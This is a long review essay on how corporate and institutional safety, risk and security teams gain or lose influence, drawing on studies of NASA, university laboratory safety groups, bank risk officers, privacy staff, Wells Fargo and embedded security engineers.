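Repenning and Sterman attribute the neglect of prevention to timing. A factory that skips maintenance has more hours for production, so output rises at once, then falls months later as the machines wear out. Spending more time on maintenance lowers output at first and raises it later. Managers who have to hit this week's target choose the quick gain, then fall further behind as the machines deteriorate, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Skipping a safety review is tempting for a similar reason.

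The trap also affects careers. Companies that are always dealing with a crisis promote the people who rescue troubled projects. Repenning and Sterman spoke to one project leader who said they had got their position this way. Those who rise this way tend to favor others like themselves. Safety staff who quietly prevent a crisis compete for credit with people who have just solved one in public, and after some years most of the people giving out credit will have made their own careers in emergencies.

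Repenning and Sterman argue that managers tend to blame poor results on lazy workers rather than a badly designed process, because people look for causes close to the event. In their example, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from dropping training and improvement. The manager can't see where the hours came from and credits all six to the pressure. This overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three and seems to confirm the belief that workers were slacking.

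Product managers and safety staff could easily misjudge each other in the same way. When a reviewer refuses a launch, the manager may blame the reviewer because the refusal is much easier to see than the manager's own silence six weeks earlier. The reviewer concludes from the late request that product managers are careless and adds another form, which gives managers another reason to stay away. One firm in the study responded to engineers' shortcuts by appointing "compliance managers" whose only job was to enforce its new development process.

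The study applies to safety teams only by analogy, because the engineers were hiding problems from their own bosses, who controlled their careers. If people conceal that much from their bosses, some of what safety staff take for distrust of them may be fear of missing a deadline.

### Leveson's model of NASA's technical authority

A group led by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied similar methods directly to a safety function. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA planned an Independent Technical Authority with strong formal powers. NASA's chief engineer would control technical standards and approve any exceptions to them. The chief engineer would delegate much of this to senior engineers called warrant holders, whose budgets and managers were separate from those of the shuttle programme.

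In 2005 the MIT group analysed how the plan could go wrong. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* lists four general dangers: the authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the spacecraft. The group expected that forbidding safe actions and taking too long would both erode NASA's support for the authority. If reviews became a bottleneck, engineers would start to ignore the need for approval and work around the warrant holders. The group therefore advised NASA to assess immediately how far its staff accepted the new arrangement.

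The group also built a computer simulation, described in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005). In the simulation, the authority's credibility is part of a feedback loop. A credible authority attracts the best engineers, whose sound decisions keep risk low and credibility high. If it loses credibility, it attracts weaker staff and makes worse decisions.

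The group ran the simulation 200 times, varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its credibility still slipped after the early success, because people began to regard safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. In the remaining runs, credibility rose quickly, then fell past a tipping point, and accidents became frequent. The accidents led to more funding for safety analysis, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it.

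In the failing runs, the overwhelmed safety staff issue large numbers of waivers, which are permissions to depart from the requirements, so that the shuttle can continue to fly. A team caught in the loop may therefore start by refusing a lot and end by approving almost everything, and anyone who judged it by its refusals alone might mistake the final stage for a recovery. The waivers are also a poor warning sign in the simulation because they pile up only once risk is already climbing fast. Dulac and colleagues suggest watching who applies for the authority's jobs instead, because employees know well which posts carry prestige.

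These results follow from the group's assumptions. The group based its equations on Leveson's long experience with NASA, interviews, accident reports and the authority's own plans, and it chose to include the credibility loop. The figure of three quarters depends on the choice of 30% and is a poor guide to the odds for a real safety team. The simulation is more informative about how an authority fails. Fairly small differences in staffing, resources or support were enough to separate a lasting authority from a failed one, and extra resources came too late to reverse a collapse.

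### Was the team weak before it was unpopular?

The simulation does not establish what starts the decline. *ESMD Final Report*, a later study by the same group for NASA's exploration directorate, traces the failing runs to combinations of handicaps such as too few resources and no power over operational decisions. An authority with those handicaps was already weak before others stopped respecting it.

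A rival account of the blocker reputation is that managers overrule or bypass a team because it has no power, and call it a blocker afterwards. *Security is not the department of “No”*, an essay in the security industry newsletter Venture in Security, makes this argument about computer security teams. According to the essay, these teams mostly refuse small things, such as a dubious browser extension or direct access to live systems. When a refusal would delay an important feature or endanger a quarterly sales target, other people make the decision. They have often settled many of the important choices before the security team gets involved.

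If this is right, a security team could be known for refusing requests and still have almost no influence. Colleagues would see it refuse browser extensions every week but never stop a launch. They would also involve it late because they don't need its consent, which is a simpler reason than fear.

The essay names some exceptions, including large cryptocurrency exchanges, where a successful attack could put the company out of business. Security teams there can delay products and change plans, and according to the essay their leaders are among the least likely to abuse that power. If true, this would count against a simple version of the loop, in which more power to stop work leads to more blocks and a worse reputation. But the essay offers no data to support the claim, and such companies can presumably hire unusually good security chiefs, which might explain the restraint.

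Calling a security team an obstacle may also be a pretext, as Ashenden and Sasse's account of senior managers implies. Managers who would rather take a risk can say "security always says no", which sounds better in a meeting than admitting that preference.

The evidence is mixed. The ethics staff had friendly colleagues, but their work was still a low priority, which shows that a team can be weak without a bad reputation. The biosafety officers Huising studied had formal authority, but they lost control of their own work after researchers complained about them. That sequence fits the loop better, though it comes from one university.

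Both accounts can be true. Managers might overrule a team at first because its work has low priority, and then bring it in later and later because it has become known as an obstacle. In that case, the loop would prolong the team's weakness without having caused it.

The order affects what a team should do. A team that believes in the loop will be tempted to refuse less. ramimac.me's *Saying No*, a security practitioner's essay, argues that the profession already refuses too little, and that a team that gives up refusing lets too much risk through, takes on too much work and misses chances to explain its reasoning to other teams. If weakness came first, the team would also lose some of the little influence it had.

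### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

To test whether being seen as an obstacle reduces a safety team's influence, a researcher could begin by using company records to date each project's first contact with the team, each refusal by the team and each time managers overruled it. The researcher could also survey colleagues' opinions of the team several times a year. If managers overrule the team long before its reputation declines, the reputation can't have caused those early overrulings. Dates alone would not be conclusive, because a manager who expects a refusal may avoid the team, and the records would not show this.

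Many teams assign reviews by rota, so a better test would compare managers who happened to get a strict reviewer with similar managers who got a lenient one. If the loop is real, the managers who got a strict reviewer should contact the team later in their next project and tell it less. If managers ignore the team because it is weak, or use the label as a pretext, the choice of reviewer should make little difference, and delays in contacting the team should depend mostly on how much money is at stake. To measure candour, the researcher could compare managers' requests with the project's own documents from the same time.

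A change in the team's power would also help tell these explanations apart, for example if a regulator made its approval compulsory for some products and not others. Complaints would be hard to interpret, because more blocks will produce more complaints under any explanation. A better test would be whether managers began to take the team's advice where they could still ignore it. They probably would if the original problem was the team's weakness. If the loop between blocking and losing influence dominates, the new blocks should make managers more guarded.

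To test whether managers are using the team's reputation as a pretext for ignoring it, independent experts could rate a sample of its objections without knowing who made them or what happened next. Managers who are responding to the quality of the advice should mainly reject poorly informed objections, at least at first, whereas managers who want an excuse would reject sound ones just as often, particularly when accepting them would delay a launch.

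## How have risk and safety staff gained influence?

At the university where Huising did fieldwork, two safety groups supervised the same laboratories with the same kind of formal authority, but only one lost control of its work. Most studies of safety staff lack such a comparison. Because both groups dealt with the same researchers, differences in how the researchers treated them were probably due at least partly to the groups themselves.

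### Two groups in the same 71 laboratories

Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological hazards. Both groups helped researchers obtain licences, trained them and inspected their laboratories. Researchers in 71 laboratories used both kinds of material, so they took instructions from both groups.

The groups differed in which jobs they kept for themselves. The biosafety officers concentrated on work that needed scientific or legal knowledge and left waste, safety supplies, equipment checks and spills to contractors, other departments and the laboratories. The health physicists did all of these jobs for radioactive materials. Huising calls this scut work, a hospital term for menial tasks that less qualified people could do. It took the health physicists into each laboratory two or three times a month, while the biosafety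 officers came about once a year. The groups kept different jobs because their founders had different preferences, and neither the law nor the materials required it.

This seemed not to matter for decades. In 1999, the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university and found no major violations, but the inspectors were alarmed that nobody could explain how the university followed the rules. The university agreed to build a management system that would hand much of both groups' work to the academic departments. Neither group objected openly, but both declined to write down what they knew, and the new managers lacked the expertise to do without them. Researchers' complaints gave the managers an opportunity to intervene.

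Huising shadowed the health physicists and the biosafety officers for four months, went back regularly over the next 22, and recorded every complaint. Researchers made seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them inside the laboratory, and 13 about the biosafety officers, who settled two. The other 11 reached the managers, who made the officers write down their procedures so that departments could apply them without the officers' help. The managers also transferred responsibility for disposing of contaminated needles and glass from the biosafety officers to the health physicists, who got extra staff and money in return.

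The biosafety officers and the health physicists both required laboratory doors to stay shut, a rule researchers hated. One researcher complained that it would mean getting up about 40 times a day, and that opening doors with chemicals in your hands was more dangerous than leaving them open. When department staff asked the biosafety officers which law required the rule, the officers admitted that none did, and the university dropped it and replaced the signs. Nobody raised the health physicists' identical rule with the managers.

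### What the menial work was good for

Researchers did not like the health physicists' demands any better. They called them a "nuisance" and a "pimple on the ass of progress", and one professor introduced a health physicist to the laboratory as someone there to talk about "some bullshit". The health physicists still kept their authority, which suggests that a reputation as an obstacle is not enough by itself to make a safety team lose it. They kept it because researchers complained to their faces and went no further.

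Huising gives three reasons for this. The first is favours. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, the biology department spent 70 minutes learning that it would have to hire outside technicians to move its chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then took less than five minutes to promise that his group would survey, pack and move everything radioactive if the laboratories stopped using it two days beforehand. A professor and an administrator thanked him afterwards as the only one who ever stuck up for them. Another time the group lent its own laboratory to a demanding professor, who in return gave it useful information about colleagues and other departments for years.

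The health physicists also corrected mistakes in private. When one of them found a contaminated needle in the ordinary rubbish, the researcher responsible complained that the training had been confusing. The health physicist listened, had the researcher retrieve the needle, left a proper container and got the whole laboratory retrained within a week. The managers never heard about it. The biosafety officers found similar mistakes at annual inspections and issued formal reprimands, often to people who were confused about which waste went in which bin.

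Finally, the health physicists listened to complaints. When they found a door open, they let everyone in the room grumble, agreed that the rule was annoying, and still asked for the door to be shut. Over the next two days, one of them put his head round the door and waved. Their sympathy was believable because they had to get their own carts through the same doors.

The visits also gave health physicists information that didn't depend on researchers filling in forms candidly, which matters for any team that relies on what colleagues choose to tell it. They checked for contamination with Geiger counters and took samples from floors and sinks. They noticed which laboratories were tense because a publication was close, and went there more often because that was when people made mistakes. Similarly, waste contractors told a junior biosafety officer when biological waste containers appeared outside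 a laboratory that had never produced any before, and he had found several new laboratories working with pathogens that way. A senior colleague couldn't see why this was necessary, since the rules required laboratories to register.

### How far the comparison goes

Both groups worked in the same laboratories, which rules out the explanation that one had more difficult colleagues. But there were only two groups, and they also dealt with different hazards. A Geiger counter finds most radioactive spills quickly, and the material decays. Biological material can multiply, and some of its dangers are unknown, so questions about it may be harder to settle on the spot. Huising judges the known risks to be similar and points out that unknown dangers could have strengthened the biosafety officers' claim to authority. Differences in personality and leadership are harder to rule out.

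The managers wanted to take over both groups' work before they heard any complaints, so the complaints were partly a convenient reason for something they already meant to do. Huising adds that complaints would have had little effect without a system that collected them and passed them up. The case therefore gives less support to the idea that unpopularity destroys influence than the sequence of complaint and loss suggests, because unpopularity hurt the groups when powerful managers could use it to justify taking over their work.

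The method is also expensive. Visiting 100 laboratories every two weeks comes to 2,600 visits a year, which the university was willing to pay for. Some professions could not copy the method, because established assistants already do their menial work. Others can do something similar. For example, a security engineer can write the fix for a flaw instead of sending the developers a ticket about it.

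### Tools that managers want

*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) reports a five-year field study of two banks based in Britain. It found that risk managers gained influence partly through personal connections with decision makers and partly through what it calls toolmaking, which means adopting, using and reworking tools, such as reports, that other managers use. The study's main addition is its attention to tools, since earlier research had mostly looked at connections and the organisation chart.

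*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) contrasts two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two risk departments had equal influence on paper, but Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important issues where their expertise might help, then built tools to apply it, such as a quarterly risk report. They kept control of how the report worked, but included business managers' insights and made sure everybody could understand the findings. Anglo's risk managers did only some of this well.

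A regular report probably helps because it reaches managers before they make up their minds, and because people find it awkward to dismiss a document they helped write. But the evidence is weaker than Huising's. Saxon and Anglo had different managers, so some of the difference may have come from the audience. Mikes and colleagues also drew their list of skills from the same two banks whose difference it is meant to explain, so testing it would require two more banks.

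Mikes (2014), in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, shows in more detail how a tool can give risk staff influence. Electroworks, a Canadian power company, had paid four consulting firms in turn to map its risks. According to the man who later became chief risk officer, each charged a quarter of a million dollars and delivered a nice report, and nothing happened. He then took on the job with a team of two. In his workshops, managers voted anonymously on how likely each risk was, how much harm it would do and how well the company controlled it. They discussed the results between rounds of voting.

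The important step was linking this to funding. Engineers who wanted money for a project had to estimate how much risk it would remove per dollar spent, and the company ranked proposals by that estimate. This gave the engineers a reason to learn the risk team's methods instead of trying to avoid them. They learned them so well that by 2004 they no longer needed the investment department that had helped design the forms, and the company dissolved it. The risk team survived, but the episode shows that a department can make itself unnecessary by teaching others to do its work.

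The chief risk officer also headed internal audit, which might have made people careful about what they admitted in a workshop. He kept the workshop records confidential and separate from the audit files, and wore a baseball cap labelled with the job he was doing that day.

Electroworks and a toy maker that Mikes also studied both later moved their chief risk officer further down the hierarchy, and both officers kept the same influence. Neither had asked for more staff or more formal power. These cases are weak evidence that safety teams don't need either, because Mikes wrote about the two officers for their apparent success, and a modest risk officer whom everyone ignored would be much harder to notice.

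### Compliance champions and business partners

Both of those officers avoided two labels that banks commonly give to risk staff, "compliance champion" and "business partner". A compliance champion builds the controls that regulators require and checks that people follow them. A business partner helps managers make decisions. Mikes warns in *Risk Management at Crunch Time* that staff who rely too heavily on the regulator lose credibility as advisers, while staff who put too much into advising may enforce controls weakly.

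Mikes surveyed and interviewed senior risk officers at 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis. Eight of the 15 chief risk officers were highly involved in their banks' strategic decisions. Four of them, whom Mikes calls strategic controllers, gained influence by building models that put a price on the risk each business took. Their banks used those prices to judge each business's performance. The other four, the strategic advisers, had less complete models and gained influence by using their long experience of what goes wrong to challenge the assumptions in business plans. Good models were not enough on their own, since the risk department at another bank had finished the necessary model but its chief had comparatively little say.

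These scores measure access, because Mikes asked whether risk officers took part in acquisitions, gave internal advice and attended to emerging risks. Risk officers can do all of that without preventing anything. The crisis became visible within months of the last interviews, and Mikes wrote that it was too early to say which banks had coped better.

*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) examines where risk officers at seven banks drew the boundary of their job. At four of the banks, they concentrated on what they could measure. The chief risk officer of "Bank A" told the board why expected losses on a type of loan had risen, but considered it the board's business to imagine a very different economy. After heavy losses in the crisis, a risk director at "Bank B" said that he had not been the person to suggest a change of course, because "it's not my job".

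Risk officers at the other three banks trusted the numbers less and claimed a broader role. At "Goethebank", the chief risk officer thought the main risk was that the bank might have the wrong strategy. When Mikes asked whether this intruded on other departments' work, the officer replied that it was what a chief risk officer was paid for. In the risk meetings of the bank's insurance business, participants spent 15 to 30 minutes on measured risks and 45 to 90 minutes on issues that nobody could quantify.

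A team that defines its job narrowly is hard to contradict and hard to blame, but it is left out of the largest decisions. A team that claims a wider role has to defend judgements it can't prove. Safety staff may therefore have chosen some of the weakness they complain about, perhaps because it was comfortable. At five of the seven banks, though, Mikes interviewed only risk staff, who would have reason after a large loss to remember their job as narrower than it was.

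### Is acceptance bought by asking for less?

Compliance officers changed the wording of their advice when they stopped saying "ethics", but such a change need not alter the content. The worry is that safety staff win acceptance by changing the content too. Mikes describes what looks like a case of this at "Fraser Bank".

Fraser's risk staff estimated how much capital the bank needed to absorb a very bad loss, and charged each business unit for its share. In the mid-1990s they came to believe some units were taking more risk than the formula showed, and proposed a new formula. The fastest-growing unit, which also made the largest profit, called its new charge unacceptably high. For two years its experts attacked the method as eccentric and accused the head of the risk team of a personal "vendetta". The head and the team eventually left the bank.

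The successor had worked in that unit. A committee that included the most powerful units guided the new project, which settled on a method close to the industry average. The method raised charges for all units without radically changing any unit's position, and everyone approved it in November 2002. The risk staff gained a lasting say in how the bank measured performance and rewarded people. They may also have charged the fast-growing unit less than they would have liked.

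The first team lost after making an unwelcome claim, and the second won with a milder one. The first team's figures may have been wrong, so this doesn't prove that the second team gave in. Mikes studied the politics of the calculation and did not try to establish the true figure.

The health physicists conceded less. They rarely bent their rules, and the offer to move the laboratories came with a condition. They did overlook small things, such as a coffee cup in the bin, and, more seriously, they repaired faults off the record. "If you find something in a lab, you fix it," one told Huising, adding that no one outside would know. This kept the researchers friendly, but if needles turned up in the rubbish at ten laboratories, the health physicists would know without the university finding out. The inspectors had objected to this in 1999, when they found that the university was safe but couldn't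 explain why.

Privacy staff at technology companies provide the harshest example. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. According to Northeastern Law's announcement of the book, *In Industry Unbound, Waldman Exposes how Big Tech Systematically Undermines Our Privacy*, companies manipulate and co-opt privacy professionals into serving surveillance, whatever the professionals intend. Safety staff are co-opted when they come to serve the aims of the people they are supposed to check.

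Risk and safety staff gain much of their influence through paperwork. Privacy law leaves companies to work out what compliance means in practice, and they do so with checklists, records and impact assessments. New Rambler Review's *Plus ça change*, a review of the book, calls the result a symbolic structure that lets companies escape accountability. A privacy team may show the usual signs of influence, in that it hears about projects early, works well with engineers and isn't called a blocker. It may complete an assessment for every product while the products go on collecting the same data as before.

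Staff may not notice that they have been co-opted. In the chapter *Privacy Compliance*, Waldman (2021) reports that many privacy professionals regard corporate-friendly ideas about privacy as common sense. ThinkND's interview summary, *When Privacy is a Facade for Data Extraction*, lists among Waldman's main findings that technology employees had a false picture of what their companies were doing about privacy. Unlike a risk officer who knowingly softens an objection, one whose idea of a reasonable objection has shifted will sincerely report having compromised on nothing. Interviews with safety staff, the source of most research on their influence, are therefore a poor way to detect co-optation.

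The privacy blog TeachPrivacy disputes Waldman's conclusion, arguing that many privacy programmes are generally a good thing despite significant shortcomings in privacy law and compliance. Co-optation is presumably a greater danger where the safety team's advice threatens the organisation's main source of income. Some technology companies make their money from the data that privacy staff would restrict, whereas laboratory researchers gain nothing from a contaminated sink.

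### Advice that nobody follows

Safety advice protects people only if it is followed. Fraser's first risk team kept its principles but did not change the fast-growing unit's charges. The biosafety officers did not soften their rule about doors and lost it entirely, while the health physicists' doors were at least sometimes shut.

Risk staff can also have influence while refusing deals. At "Bank E", which made very large loans in emerging markets, risk officers had to approve each deal, and Mikes found that their influence over the people proposing deals was growing. The deputy chief risk officer described turning down a sugar company with excellent-looking accounts because its profits depended on government subsidies. Colleagues grumbled, and nobody offered congratulations when the subsidies later disappeared and the company failed. The chief credit officer held long meetings with dealmakers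 to learn how each of them thought, and in particular when enthusiasm would lead them to exaggerate. This close relationship made the scrutiny sharper. These are the officers' own stories, and people remember the refusals that turned out well. Mikes does not say how many deals they refused or how many of those would have turned out fine.

Whether a safety team prevents more harm by softening its stance depends on which objections it gives up. In an invented example, a company's projects contain 90 minor hazards that would each do 1 unit of harm and 10 severe ones that would each do 50. A strict team objects to all of them, and managers accept 20% of its objections. An accommodating team doesn't object to the severe hazards, because fixing them would delay important launches, and managers accept 80% of its objections to the minor ones.

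| | Strict team | Accommodating team |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 90 minor, 10 severe | 90 minor |
| Share that managers accept | 20% | 80% |
| Hazards fixed | 18 minor, 2 severe | 72 minor |
| Harm prevented | 118 | 72 |

The accommodating team changes 72 decisions and the strict team only 20, yet the strict team prevents more harm. The number of changed decisions is usually a good guide to influence, but here it ranks the teams in the wrong order. The strict team would lose its lead if managers accepted only one of its severe objections, because it would then prevent 68 units of harm, slightly less than the accommodating team. The reply is strongest where a strict team loses nearly every important argument and the accommodating team gives up trivial demands to save its goodwill for serious ones. Overlooking the coffee cup in the bin was probably a good concession of this kind.

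### Telling influence from co-optation

If managers accept a growing share of a safety team's advice, they may have started listening, or the team may have stopped asking for anything difficult. To tell which, a researcher has to measure the team's standards separately from how often its advice is accepted.

To test whether a safety team has been co-opted, a researcher could mix files for invented projects in with the team's real reviews, with the team's consent but without saying which files are invented. Each file contains a hazard that company rules require fixing, and comes in two versions, one where the repair takes a few days and one where it would delay a major launch. Reviewers see one version at random. A team that has kept its standards should object equally often to both, while a co-opted team should overlook the hazard more often when fixing it would delay the launch. The researcher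 could also vary whether the project seems to come from a friendly department or an unfamiliar one, to see whether goodwill makes reviewers more lenient.

Repeating this every year would show whether the team objects less as it becomes more welcome. If managers accept more of the team's advice on real cases while its answers to the invented files stay the same, the team has gained influence. If the answers soften as acceptance rises, some of the apparent gain comes from asking for less. The method would also detect changes in standards that staff haven't noticed in themselves, since it doesn't rely on self-assessment.

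Some workplaces allow a more direct check. Huising could not show that the health physicists' approach made anyone safer, because the two groups did not differ in accidents or failures in the university's earlier records. Contamination, unlike accidents, is common enough to count. An outsider could take unannounced samples from benches and sinks in the laboratories where the health physicists got on best with the researchers, and compare them with samples from laboratories where they were still strangers.

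## Should safety staff sit inside product teams or apart from them?

The health physicists at the university Huising studied visited each laboratory two or three times a month but belonged to a separate safety group, so they saw the work up close without working for the researchers. It is hard to combine that closeness with independence. A company can embed its safety staff in the teams whose work they check, or keep them together in a central department. Embedded staff tend to hear about problems early, but they may depend on the manager whose project they ought to question. Central staff can object more freely, but they may barely understand the project.

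### Woods's four requirements

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Congress wanted to check NASA's plans for reforming its safety office. Congressional staff asked David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who studies safety in complex organisations, how to design a safety office that worked. Woods (2012) writes in *How to design a safety organization* that the question came as a complete surprise.

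Woods called the difficulty of the job "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on a project when they raise doubts that delay it. Their gun is empty because they have little to suggest when the project's managers ask how to make it safer without missing deadlines. Managers gradually push them aside. An accident makes safety staff bolder for a while, but the deadlines remain and people forget the accident.

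To escape this, Woods argues, a safety organisation has to be four things at once:

- Independent: it challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk.
- Involved: it takes part in everyday decisions. It might own the technical standards, grant waivers from them, join reviews before a launch and help decide what counts as an anomaly.
- Informed: it finds out how people really do the work, which often differs from how managers imagine it.
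- Informative: it uses that knowledge to change managers' picture of the risks, and to direct money and effort to the weakest points.

Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict. People who challenge senior managers bring unwelcome news, and managers may respond by keeping them away from real decisions and busy compiling irrelevant statistics. Placing safety staff near the top of the organisation doesn't solve this, because it can leave them even further from daily operations. Involvement also creates a problem, because a safety office that granted a waiver last year has to criticise itself if it now thinks the waiver was a mistake.

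Woods argues that the safety group should be funded directly, without the money passing through headquarters, and that its leaders should be chosen by, and answer to, people outside the normal chain of command. Woods expects senior managers to try to dominate the group from time to time, and these protections are meant to help it withstand those attempts. The group should also have real work to do, with a substantial budget for helping other units, for example by training people to respond to anomalies. A project that is behind schedule most needs extra safety work and can least afford it, so a safety group that can pay for the work is more useful than one that can only demand it.

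Woods argues from experience and doesn't compare organisations that adopted the design with those that didn't. The closest thing to evidence is an analogy with fisheries and irrigation systems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage such shared resources well through several overlapping authorities, and that a single commanding authority tends to do badly. Woods suggests that safety margins are like a fishery, and that each manager depletes them a little to meet a target.

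### NASA's safety offices

NASA's safety staff were neither independent nor much involved. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the problem to 1967, when a fire in a test capsule killed three astronauts. Congress then made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw.

After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an official commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters office that year, but its head did not get that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were checking. In 1990, Congress's auditors recommended central funding, which most NASA safety managers thought would make them independent. NASA had still not introduced it when it lost the shuttle Columbia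 in 2003.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find safety staff deeply engaged in the reviews before launch and in the teams running the mission, but found that they were not, even though the shuttle programme funded them. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's heat protection on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it without good engineering reasons. Safety staff did not speak up, and many of them may no longer have known enough to do so. Under a contract signed in 1996, NASA transferred much of its responsibility for safety to a contractor, gave up tens of thousands of government inspections and lost many of its own experts.

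The investigators knew how the flight had ended, which made any weakness look decisive. NASA had funded its safety offices in much the same way during many successful flights, so it is unclear whether central funding would have saved Columbia. The history does show that a new office at headquarters changes little if the staff who do the checking still depend on the same budgets.

### Wells Fargo's risk officers

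The American bank Wells Fargo let its divisions run themselves, under the motto "run it like you own it". Its branch division, the Community Bank, set sales targets so high that some employees opened accounts customers had not authorised. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such violations. The risk officer closest to the problem knew a good deal about it.

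According to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors, the division under investigation had its own risk officer, who reported to the division's head and had only a secondary, "dotted-line" relationship with the central risk department. The risk officer knew about the misconduct and had helped improve the systems that detected it. But when the bank's head of security reported a worrying trend, the risk officer replied that he made it sound "so much worse than it is". Before one management meeting, the risk officer preferred to describe the current state of the problem aloud because regulators would see the slides. The risk officer also disputed the number of dismissals, and the figure was dropped from a report to the board's risk committee.

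The central department could do little about this. The chief risk officer could not give the divisions orders and depended on the division's risk officer for information. By 2012, he suspected that the sales targets were leading to bad sales. He asked the division to explain itself to a committee of senior managers, but its presentation was full of jargon. When a regional manager confided in him about the targets, the head of the division told the manager to stop talking to the chief risk officer.

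The directors concluded that a strong central risk function works best. The bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its divisions to the central department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. The report came out too early to show whether this helped, and some of its evidence suggests that moving people would not have been enough. The central officer responsible for operational risk, who didn't work for the division, had known that it dismissed about 1,000 people a year over sales practices and considered the number low for a business of that size.

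There are also reasons to be careful with the account from Wells Fargo's independent directors. They were investigating a bank they helped to govern, and the head of the division declined to be interviewed. Executives had earlier credited the decentralised structure with helping the bank through the 2008 financial crisis. The directors also identified the sales targets, and the pressure to meet them, as the root of the problem, and a central risk officer would have faced those targets too.

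### A central team cut off from the work

Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Security Responses in Software Development*, describe the opposite failure. They studied 23 developers at two British companies over two and a half years. One was a software house that an international management consultancy had bought in 2016. Before the purchase, engineers built security in from the start, using prototypes to find risks and discuss them with clients. The new owner added a dedicated security team, more layers of approval and detailed written specifications.

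The security team and the engineers then worked in parallel, with little contact. The requirement in a specification might be that a system had "got to be highly secure", but months could pass before anybody discussed what that involved. Lopez and colleagues also recorded a project in which this separation led to failed security audits late in development. One engineer said they now thought about compliance, whereas before they had thought about "practically how you develop a secure system".

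These are the developers' views, and people who have just lost some freedom in a takeover may judge the new owner's rules harshly. The researchers did not measure whether the software became less secure. But the complaint is specific and fits the loop of late contact and refusal described earlier.

The other company had also been bought by a larger one with a central security department, but it had a respected engineer on site who pushed for better security and began writing coding standards. When a tester discovered that clients' data could be exposed through the browser, the developers skipped their normal procedure and fixed it at once. The engineer still found it hard to persuade senior managers to support bigger security projects. In Woods's terms, this company had involvement and information but lacked a strong voice with senior management.

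### When independence fails

In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), the economists Landier, Sraer and Thesmar worked out when an independent, well-informed risk manager would still fail to restrain a trader.

In their model, the trader picks one of two assets, and the risk manager approves the purchase or refuses it. The assets have the same expected value at the outset, but one is riskier, with larger gains and larger losses. Both people then see a signal about which asset will succeed, which is right more often than not. The trader earns a bonus on gains and doesn't pay for losses, so the risky asset is tempting even when the signal favours the safer one. When it does, the trader picks the safer asset only if

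q × a₁ × b₁ > (1 − q) × a₂ × b₂

where q is the chance that the signal is right, a₁ and a₂ are the chances that the risk manager approves the safer and the risky asset, and b₁ and b₂ are the trader's bonuses if they succeed.

The risk manager approves a purchase if the expected reward exceeds the cost of tying up the bank's capital. A risk manager who earns the same whichever asset succeeds will more often approve the one the signal favours. The trader knows this, and may propose that asset to improve the chance of approval, even when another could bring a larger bonus. Independence therefore works mainly by changing what the trader proposes, so a good risk manager might refuse very little.

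An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The signal is right 75% of the time. The trader earns 1 unit if the safer asset succeeds, and the risk manager normally earns 1 unit if an approved asset succeeds. The cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The table shows the largest bonus on the risky asset at which the trader still follows the signal.

| Arrangement | Largest bonus at which the trader still follows the signal |
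|---|---|
| Every purchase goes through without review | 3 units |
| The risk manager earns the same from either asset | 9 units |
| The same, but the trader can reward approval of the risky asset, for example with a job | 5 units |
| The risk manager earns three times as much if the risky asset succeeds | 3 units |

The independent risk manager approves the safer asset 75% of the time and the risky one 25% of the time, which triples the bonus needed to tempt the trader to choose the risky asset. A risk manager who shares in the gains approves both 75% of the time, so the review doesn't affect the trader's choice.

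Even an independent risk manager fails once the bonus on the risky asset passes 9 units. A bank can therefore lose the benefit of independent risk staff by raising traders' bonuses or letting them trade riskier assets, even if the risk staff's own pay stays the same. Poor information lowers the limit, to 2.25 units if the signal is right only 60% of the time. Landier and colleagues suggest charging more for capital when a purchase goes against the available information, though this also works badly when the information is poor.

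A safety team gains little from independence if it doesn't know what is going on. In the model, the risk manager sees the same signal as the trader. Without that signal, the risk manager in the example would approve both assets equally often, and the limit would drop back to 3 units, the same as with no review. The central team at the British consultancy had no comparable information.

This is all theory, which the paper does not test with data. Its examples are the financial crisis and Société Générale, a French bank where a trader lost about €5 billion. The bank's internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee in the department that processed the trades.

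### A security engineer inside the team

The most detailed evidence on embedding comes from a software company whose managers had just told developers to take security more seriously. *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) draws on the work of a doctoral student who spent three days a week there as an engineer for eight months. One of the development team's five software engineers was a security specialist.

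For the first three months, the new policy had little effect. It produced two sets of compliance tasks, which the specialist and one colleague worked on alone, outside the team's regular plan. The rest of the team heard about the tasks only in short morning updates. The specialist complained that all this effort was going in "but nothing is being done about it". An automated scanner found outdated components and stopped engineers from adding new code, so the team switched it off by default and filed a task to deal with the problems later.

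Things changed when the specialist began mapping how someone could attack the team's own products and showed everyone the results. The specialist also organised meetings in which each engineer scored the risk of a security flaw and the group then discussed any differences until it agreed. Anyone who changed their score had to explain why. The specialist learned from these discussions too, finding out from the lead engineer that a secret key had ended up on a public server because of an old method of delivering the software to customers.

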